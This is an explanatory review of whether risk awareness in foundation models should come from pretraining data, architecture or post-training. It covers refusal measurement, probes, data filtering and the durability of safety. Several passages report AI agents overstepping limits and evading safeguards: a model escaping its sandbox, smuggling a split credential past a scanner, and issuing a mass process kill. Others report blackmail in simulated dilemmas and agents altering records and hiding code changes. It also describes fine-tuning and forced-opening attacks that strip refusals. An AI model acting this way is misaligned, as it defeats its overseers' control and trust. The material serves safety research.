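# Building risk awareness into foundation models through pretraining or architecture

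## How foundation models are trained, and what built-in risk awareness would mean

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or the controller of a household robot. Risk awareness is the ability to recognise that a situation, request or action could cause harm, and to let that recognition guide behaviour. Current models recognise potential harm far more often than they let it guide what they do. Developers train most foundation models to predict enormous amounts of text first, and only afterwards to refuse dangerous requests or to ask before doing something irreversible. Some researchers want the ability to recognise hazards to come earlier, from the text the model first learns from or from the model's design. Others think that ordinary training on text already supplies this ability.

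### From raw text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "fire" a probability of 0.05 in the sentence "Hot oil left on a lit stove can catch fire," the penalty is about 3.0; at 0.6 it is about 0.5. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts, including many about fire. But the penalty depends only on the probability given to the correct token, not on whether the text describes something harmful, so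 the model is trained in the same way to predict a fire brigade's leaflet and an arsonist's manual.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both patterns occur in documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

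Developers now usually add a stage called midtraining between the base model and the assistant. It keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more selective body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Because the objective does not change, midtraining can reasonably be counted as the last part of pretraining. The K2 Team trained the largest of its six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The figures for *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model family, were up to 5.9 trillion and 100 billion.

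Developers now write or rewrite much of the text they use for pretraining. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, and the data include worked reasoning and examples of instruction following. Rewriting some pretraining text for safety would therefore be a smaller change than it would have been a few years ago.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is rated better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most safety training happens during post-training, and much of it teaches the model to imitate or prefer refusals.

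Training often continues after a model's release. A company might fine-tune a chatbot, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to make it better at the company's line of work. Even benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data and isn't intended to weaken safety, can weaken it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, initially refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it begins its reply with a plan for the robbery, but it still refuses after the same amount of training on school mathematics.

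Besides the data, a designer can change the architecture, which is the components of a model or agent and how they connect. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each read a running list of numbers for each token and add to those numbers. A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks, so the largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion of its about 375 billion weights per token. An agent's architecture also includes whatever surrounds the network, such as its tools, its memory, and any separate program that can veto an action.

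### Three kinds of hazard

The hazard may be a danger to people in a scene rather than a harmful request, and the model may not have been asked anything at all. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PaSBench, a test of 416 such cases, presented as pictures or as written logs of someone's day. In one kind of case, a person is about to eat wild mushrooms.

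With a harmful request, by contrast, the danger lies in what the user would do with the answer, and the right response is usually to decline. Examples include asking how to rob a bank and most of the questions in the best-known safety benchmarks.

The model's own actions can also cause harm, even when the request is legitimate. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that turns off the security cameras when a user who is leaving home asks it to turn off the electrical devices. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) includes requests such as freeing disk space on a full computer, where the agent has to infer that it should keep important files. Another request is to dispatch firefighters to a burning house. Refusing would be close to the worst thing the agent could do, so a habit of refusal doesn't help. All 19 open-weight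 models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, and they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

A single situation can combine these hazards. If a user tells a robot to put a box of tissues on the stove, and the burner is on, the danger is in the scene and the robot's own action would trigger it. Still, a result about one hazard is weak evidence about the others, and papers on "safety" often measure only how models respond to harmful requests.

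### Four grades of risk awareness

Suppose a cook leaves a pan of hot oil unattended on a lit stove. A model could be aware of the risk in four increasingly demanding senses.

1. *Knowing the fact.* Asked whether hot oil left on a lit stove can catch fire, the model says yes and can explain why. No kitchen is involved.
2. *Recognising the hazard when asked.* Shown a picture of this kitchen and asked whether anything in it is dangerous, the model points to the pan.
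3. *Noticing it unasked.* Shown the same picture and asked where the salt is, the model finds the salt and also mentions that the oil is unattended.
4. *Acting on it.* Controlling a robot with orders to lay the table, the model first turns off the burner, or calls the cook back. It does not carry a paper tablecloth past the flame.

The same grades apply to the other hazards. For example, a chatbot may classify a request as harmful when asked to classify it, but comply when a user sends it as an ordinary message.

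Two results suggest that the distinction is worth making. In PaSBench, Yuan and colleagues took the written logs in which Gemini-2.5-pro, a strong model of early 2025, had failed to give a warning, then gave the model the relevant safety rule and asked whether anything in the log broke it. The model found the problem in 1,217 of 1,646 cases, about 74%. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the follow-up question supplied the rule and the original prompt had already told the model to act as a reminder assistant, which is easier than noticing a hazard while doing another task.

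Much newer models also show a gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models control of simulated robot arms and instructions that would cause harm if carried out in the given scene. When asked directly, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper current models, judged 95.6% of the instructions risky. When it controlled the arm, it caused the harm in 63.4% of episodes. Anyone claiming that a model "has" risk awareness therefore needs to specify how far that awareness extends, from recognising risks to acting on them.

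### Two meanings of "built-in"

Calling a trait "built-in" can mean that it comes from pretraining or the architecture rather than a later safety stage, or that it survives further training. People conflate the two because it seems natural that what a model learns first and longest should be hardest to remove. This is a hypothesis, and further training could remove a trait learned in pretraining or fail to remove one added later.

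A trait learned in pretraining can be lost during fine-tuning. For example, a developer could mix thousands of warnings about hot oil into the pretraining text, and the base model would then generate warnings about unattended pans. If a restaurant chain fine-tuned that model on menu orders, it could stop generating them.

Plaut's experiments are a real case of the reverse, in which safety was added late and lasted, at least through one further round of training. Plaut took four models that had already been through ordinary post-training, trained them to act more safely as agents, and then trained them again purely for helpfulness. Compared with models that had received only the helpfulness training, these models kept 84% of the safety gain. To illustrate the calculation with invented scores, if the helpfulness-only models score 1.0 on safety, the safety-trained models 2.0, and the models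 with both stages 1.84, the share that persists is (1.84 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0), or 84%.

Originating in pretraining also doesn't determine how long a trait lasts. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started adding the same kinds of safety text at different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, and with ordinary text generation, the model trained on this text from about a fifth of the way through held up best. It did better than the model trained on such text from the start, so a larger amount of safety text does not explain the result.

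*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "native safety" to mean safety that a model acquires in pretraining and that survives later fine-tuning. Architectural safeguards also need to be checked for both origin and durability. A hazard detector added to a model is built-in by origin, but its durability depends on whether later training alters it and whether someone with the weights can remove it.

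### Measuring refusals and reading activations

The most common safety measurement is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A lower rate is safer. If a model complies with 8 of 400 harmful requests, its rate is 2%. If benign fine-tuning raises that number to 92, the rate rises by 21 percentage points to 23%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define attack success rate as the fraction of attacks *judged* successful, so it depends on the judge as well as on the requests and the rules for counting. For example, a model with a 2% chance of complying on each independent try scores 2% if the tester tries each request once, but about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if the tester tries each request ten times and counts a success if any attempt works. Before-and-after comparisons within one experiment are therefore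 much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so it scores a perfect 0%. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a standard test set, pairs questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" (how to stop a running computer program) with "How can I kill a person?" A model that declines both has learned to react to the word "kill". A similar problem occurs with scene-based hazards when an assistant warns about every kettle and the user eventually turns the assistant off.

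Attack success rate and over-refusal measure a model's outputs, while a linear probe examines its internal activations, the numbers a layer computes for each request. The researcher picks a layer and records its activations for a few hundred requests already labeled harmful or harmless. For Llama-3.1-8B, each request gives a vector x of 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier then learns one weight per number, and its score is w · x + b, the weighted sum plus a constant. A high score means "harmful". The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

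Probes often succeed at detecting harmful requests, but their success is easy to overstate because they respond partly to the appearance of harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes on base models and their successors with a classifier that saw only the text of each request. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's, so they were detecting more than alarming vocabulary. On a second set of prompts, the margin shrank to as little as 0.03 in one case, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

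A more basic limit is that a probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Cao and colleagues trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version (AUC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. A good probe result therefore doesn't place a model on any of the four grades, because each grade requires the model to do or say something.

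### Four positions

The oldest approach, and still the default, is to add safety after pretraining. In post-training, developers can train directly for the behaviour they want, and they can repeat the process when they find a fault, without redoing pretraining.

Advocates of changing the pretraining data argue that a comparatively small stage of training after pretraining leaves most of what the model has learned unchanged, and that further training can easily undo its effects. They would remove hazardous text, rewrite it to explain the dangers, label it, or add material about how an AI should behave.

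A third approach is to change the architecture. Some proposals put safety components inside the network. Others add a separate harm detector alongside it, as *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) does with HD-Guard, which monitors a household robot for unsafe actions in real time.

The last position is to activate knowledge the model already has. On this view, a model that has read about kitchen fires knows about the danger but doesn't reliably act on that knowledge. The probe results fit this view, as does a small finding by Chang and colleagues. When they added a reminder to the robot's instructions that the people and animals in view were living beings, harm across twelve models fell from 37.4% to 30.4% of episodes, even though the reminder taught the models nothing about stoves or cats. Most of the harm remained, however, so supporters of the other three positions can still argue that more is needed.

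Developers can use more than one approach. For example, SafeBeam, a method that Sam and colleagues tested, depends on pretraining text with a special marker near harmful content. It also changes how the model generates text, dropping draft continuations in which that marker becomes a likely next token.

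## The case for adding safety after pretraining

The first argument for adding safety in post-training is that it can take very little data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, while one of the most effective safety datasets that Anthropic has described contains 3 million tokens. That is roughly one token of safety data for every three million tokens of training text, though the comparison gives only a sense of scale because the companies and models are different.

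Because a round of post-training takes little compute, a developer can run another when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two such failures in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, which should have blocked outside access, and published the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

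OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions on long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company restored limited access. It judged the remaining misses low-severity, although one was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which had no effect only because it timed out. To prevent this behaviour through pretraining, developers would have had to foresee that a model might smuggle credentials past a scanner, or teach a disposition general enough to cover it.

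Post-training also works on models that somebody else pretrained. A hospital or a small company that downloads an open-weight model cannot choose the model's pretraining text, but it can fine-tune the model, and can fine-tune it again when its own rules change.

### One layer among several

The leading laboratories do not rely on post-training alone. The August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, lists post-training as one of five current safeguards, alongside pretraining data filtering, monitoring, access control and pre-release evaluations. In September 2026 OpenAI described its approach as a stack of refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the system, and offline abuse detection. For GPT-5.6 it had added classifiers that take the model's activations as input, much as a linear probe does.

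OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards by stage. Models in research run in sandboxes. Once staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and it adds protections against misuse when it releases the model publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety measures within training, with one section on "safe completions" and another on "alignment values training". Safe completions are answers that help as far as safety allows instead of refusing outright.

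A defender of post-training can accept that it will sometimes fail, since a monitor may catch harmful outputs that the model lets through. But monitoring also makes the model's own risk awareness harder to judge from outside. If a deployed system rarely gives out dangerous instructions, that may be in large part because a classifier blocks them.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Early refusal training mostly paired harmful requests with refusals. Deliberative alignment, a newer method that Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, trains the model to work out which rule applies before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the procedure as follows.

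1. The developer gathers harmful and harmless requests and labels each with a category, such as privacy violations or self-harm. Each category has a written policy.
2. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers.
3. Another model scores the results, and the developer discards the bad ones.
4. The developer deletes the policy from each example and fine-tunes the target model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
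5. A round of reinforcement learning often follows.

The deletion in step 4 teaches the target model to recognize risks without being asked, rather than only on request. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret. The strong model was given the privacy rule, but the target model sees only the request, so it can predict the reasoning well only if it learns to bring up the rule itself. The reasoning may not have to be elaborate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found that simple reasoning examples gave comparable safety.

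The choice of teacher model matters, though. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, its scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%. But larger teachers were not reliably better at passing on safety.

Where rules change often, a developer can keep them in a document and update them by editing it, without training the model on them. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) introduces a method for this called ALIGN3, which inserts the rules into a model's reasoning while it works on an answer. The rules on helpful behaviour come first, the safety rules come near the end, and the model checks its plan against all of them before it replies.

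### Listing the harms first

A written policy covers only the dangers its writers thought of. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to look for what could go wrong with its own answer. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where engineers list the ways a part could fail before approving the design.

An ordinary model draws its answer y directly from the request x, with probability p(y | x). An InvThink model first writes a record z of possible harms, their consequences, and constraints that would prevent them, then draws the answer from p(y | x, z). For example, if a user asks how much of an adult painkiller to give a child, the model might write "overdose", "liver damage", and "give no dose without the child's weight", then answer within that constraint.

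To teach this, Kim and colleagues had Gemini-2.5 Pro write such records for about 30,000 training conversations, with an average of 2.4 harms per request. They fine-tuned smaller models to produce the record and the answer together. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model made four attempts at each request and training reinforced those with the safest answers. The two training stages took 27 and 45 GPU-hours, which is trivial compared with pretraining.

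The results for Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, show how much each ingredient contributed. TRIDENT is a set of harmful requests in medicine, law and finance. Judge models score the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5. The insider tests put the model in a simulated company where it has a motive to do harm.

| Method | Harmfulness on TRIDENT | Harmful actions in insider tests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 3.12 | 7% |
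| InvThink as a prompt only | 2.02 | 2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.95 | 4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.62 | 2% |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 1.58 | 1% |
| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.22 | 0% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for 1.50 of the 1.90-point fall on TRIDENT, and the list of harms accounts for the remaining 0.40. The list's contribution is worthwhile, but smaller than a comparison of the top and bottom rows suggests. Telling the model to list harms, without any training, lowered the score by 1.10 points (second row). This result is arguably more interesting, because it means much of the relevant knowledge was already in the model.

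The set-up calls for caution because the reward in the last stage depends only on how safe the final answer looks, so nothing checks whether the listed harms are the right ones. A refusal also looks perfectly safe, and TRIDENT has only harmful requests, so it can't reveal whether a model refuses too much. Kim and colleagues did try a variant of the reward that subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a request that a judge considers safe. The 0% figure is also uncertain, because the true rate could be as high as 3% even when a batch of 100 trials produces no harmful action.

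### Tokens for refusing and starting again

Developers can also train a model to signal refusal with a special token. They put this token, which never occurs in normal text, at the start of every refusal in the fine-tuning data, and a different token at the start of every helpful answer. The trained model then assigns the refusal token a probability before it writes its answer. The surrounding software can refuse whenever that probability passes a threshold such as 0.5, and the developer can lower the threshold to 0.3 for a children's product without retraining the model. The lower threshold would reduce attack success and probably increase over-refusal.

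A reset token lets a model abandon an answer that has already become harmful. Each training example contains a harmful answer that breaks off halfway, then the reset token, then a safe answer. When the model produces the token, the software deletes everything before it and shows the user only what comes after. The model has to recognise the harm in its own half-written text, which helps when an attacker has tricked it into starting to comply. The method doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone running it can block the token.

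### Teaching Claude Why

The best evidence that post-training can teach more than refusals comes from Anthropic's work on its Claude models. That work builds on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent at a company can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something seriously wrong. In one such test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The hazard in these tests is the model's own action, since no user asks for anything harmful.

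In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated dilemmas that closely resembled tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Average misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed the explanations. When generating the transcripts, they also instructed the model to weigh its role carefully and be open about its uncertainty, and they removed these instructions before training. The model made the same good choices, but now discussed why the alternative would be wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

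Training on near-copies of a test makes the test a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere, so the team also built a dataset in which the *user* faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Using 3 million tokens of these conversations, in which the model never acted as an agent, the team matched the result of the 85-million-token set. As a last step in building the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so nearly all the improvement came from the quality of the reasons in the replies.

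The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an account for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This success is narrow, though, because Anthropic's follow-up in other simulated workplaces found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

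Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis of the original failure gives some support to both post-training and pretraining. Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, misconduct was higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Defenders of post-training will reply that the training simply had a gap. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat exercises sped up improvement on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Advocates of pretraining will want to change what the model expects of AIs. Anthropic does some of this too, by training on documents about Claude's values before chat training. This is close to Model Spec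 Midtraining, which teaches a model how an AI should behave while it is still learning from documents.

### Is the result shallow?

In 2024, Qi and colleagues gave the standard form of the criticism that post-training changes too little of the model. They removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less.

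Their proposed explanation is that safety alignment may be only a few tokens deep. A reply that begins "I can't help" naturally continues as a refusal, even from a base model, and one that begins "Sure, here are the steps" naturally continues with compliance. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few words. An attacker can then bypass it by forcing a different opening, and further fine-tuning can undo it by changing only those few words.

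These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and a model that reasons about a policy before it answers should be harder to steer away from that policy. But the part of the argument about fine-tuning has held up. In 2026 experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data still broke down refusals.

Pathmanathan and Huang used seven teacher models and six student models to test whether policy reasoning goes deeper. The trained students still gave some harmful answers, often after reasoning that looked sensible. But the students were inconsistent, which a single answer per request didn't show. When the researchers drew eight answers to each request, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests they had failed on the first try.

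To pick out the safe answers, the researchers then compared the student's internal activations at each answer's final token with those of the same model before safety training. Unsafe answers produced activations closer to the earlier model's, so the researchers drew eight answers and kept the one whose activations were least similar. This cut the attack success rate by a relative 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The selection method also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, a loss that many developers would not accept.

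Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the "base model". The student models, however, started as chat models such as Qwen-2.5-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The experiment shows that new safety training did not fully overwrite the original models' behaviour, but it does not establish whether that behaviour came from pretraining. If it did, that would strongly support changing the pretraining data.

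### An agent study in which safety lasted

Plaut's experiments, in which agents kept most of their safety through later helpfulness training, are the strongest reply to the charge that safety training is shallow. They used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 mostly legitimate tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user says that a patient needs a larger dose of Metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the medical record. Afterwards, it tried to look up the patient's details and asked for the dose. The model did not refuse the request, so a change to the first few words of its reply is unlikely to explain the difference.

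Plaut reports that an average of 84% of the safety gain lasted, with a range from 64% for Mistral's NeMo 12B in one of two training settings to 105% for Qwen. The excess over 100% is probably noise.

When the order was reversed, so that models learned helpfulness first and safety second, they kept only 11% of the helpfulness gain in one setting and 4% in the other. This asymmetry may mean that safety is harder to train away than helpfulness, or just that the safety training was stronger and would have dominated in either order. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out. The study also covers only one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models.

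The lasting safety came with a loss of helpfulness. Safety and helpfulness scores were negatively correlated across all the training runs, and one accounted for 77% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.77). An agent can do well on both by using its tools to find out more before it acts, and the training data contained examples of this. None of the trained models learned to do this, even when Plaut trained for both goals at once.

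Safety survived here but collapsed in Cao's experiments. The most likely reason, in line with Plaut's own guess, is that checking a dose before changing it is part of doing the job well, so training for helpfulness is unlikely to remove the habit. Training a model to follow instructions, however, directly conflicts with refusing requests. If this is right, safety should last longer when post-training teaches it as part of competence than when it teaches it as refusal.

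Kutasov and colleagues also found that models with better safety training kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. This was a less demanding test, because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. Neither they nor Plaut measured alignment elasticity in the sense that matters to advocates of pretraining. That would require giving the same later training to a model that learned safety during pretraining.

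## Removing hazardous text from pretraining data, or rewriting it with its dangers explained

Developers who want safety to come from pretraining can delete hazardous text or rewrite it to explain the danger. Deleting an arson manual, for example, is meant to keep the model from learning anything it could misuse. But a model may need to have read about arson to recognise it as dangerous, which is the reason to keep the subject and explain why arson kills people. Experiments support both approaches. They conflict less than they seem to, because deletion works well on technical facts but poorly on general habits such as going along with a harmful request.

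### Deleting documents about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed text that might help someone build a biological weapon.

To find text on hazardous biology, the team had a language model read 15,231 papers on the subject and pick out technical terms that rarely occur elsewhere. A second check narrowed these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strictest filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used only for the last 50 billion tokens, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training required.

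On two test sets, the blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents, but 42% and 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance", so the filtering presumably also removed some text about preventing epidemics.

The team used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models had failed to learn. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapon would require. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, while random guessing would score 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. General ability barely changed,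 with the unfiltered model scoring 45.7% and the mildly filtered one 44.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the material that filtering was meant to remove, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences tested. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make circuit breaking fail, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This makes sense if post-training mostly hides knowledge, because further training can then recover that knowledge without having to teach it from scratch.

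10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main problem would be finding good data. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

Deletion also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information it is given later. The filtered models answered well when the team gave them a paper's abstract along with a question about it, so an agent with a search tool could look up much of what its developer removed. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its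 weights private, which could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for vetted researchers only.

### Deleting single tokens

In *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also trained classifiers to find and remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), cite that work and *Deep Ignorance* as good evidence that document filtering suppresses knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But document filtering is crude because it has to keep or remove each document as a whole. A news story about hydroponic lettuce, for example, may contain only one sentence on salmonella.

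Rathi and Radford therefore filtered token by token. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. To label the tokens, they used an interpretability tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of describable features, and picked 600 features related to medicine. They then trained a small classifier on those labels. It reads the context on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing.

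In one version of the method, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other version, which replaces them with a placeholder, had the larger effect. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

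The filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, lost a little biology knowledge, and kept their other knowledge. Undoing the placeholder version by fine-tuning on medical papers took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading method for making a finished model forget a subject. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in labeling errors weakened the filter a lot. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, but the model then learns somewhat less about everything else.

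### What an ignorant model can still refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to decline common health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

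Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token filtering to the model only having to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. The success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models can recognise a danger they know nothing about. When Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to separate two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. A model trained without virology text might learn to refuse virology questions, but it would probably struggle to decline a question about making a virus more contagious while answering one about vaccines.

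Such a model also couldn't warn anyone. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A parent who asked it about a dose of painkiller would get no useful warning, because the model lacks basic facts about overdose. Ignorance can substitute for judgement when a request is harmful, but a developer who deletes text on a hazard also gives up some of the model's ability to warn users who haven't noticed that hazard.

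### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a clean web corpus to which they deliberately added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the data, and they kept the amount of clean text constant.

The base models became more toxic, but they also became better at identifying toxic text, and linear probes on their activations detected toxicity slightly more accurately. The most important result was how the models responded to correction. The scores below measure the toxicity of the models' replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

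| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activations away from it while the model writes. The 2.6 in the last row overstates the method's benefit, because steering that strongly also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. In a fairer comparison, the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean one (16.3 against 19.8) and predicted text better. Beyond about 10% 4chan text, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

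Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of different features overlap. If feature *i* has unit direction vᵢ, its entanglement is the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features *j*. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from it also moves them 0.8 units along some unrelated feature, which makes the model worse at something else. In a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement. Toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, so on this account, adding toxic text makes the model represent toxicity more distinctly, and a developer can then remove it with less harm to the model's other abilities.

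I expect the result to depend heavily on who controls the model. Without steering, an automated search for adversarial text succeeded about equally often against both models, in 80% of cases for the clean model and 82% for the one trained on 4chan data. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. But anyone who downloads the weights of the 4chan-trained model can leave the steering out, and then has the more toxic of the two models. Deleting hazardous text protects against that person, while training on 4chan data helps a developer who keeps control of the model.

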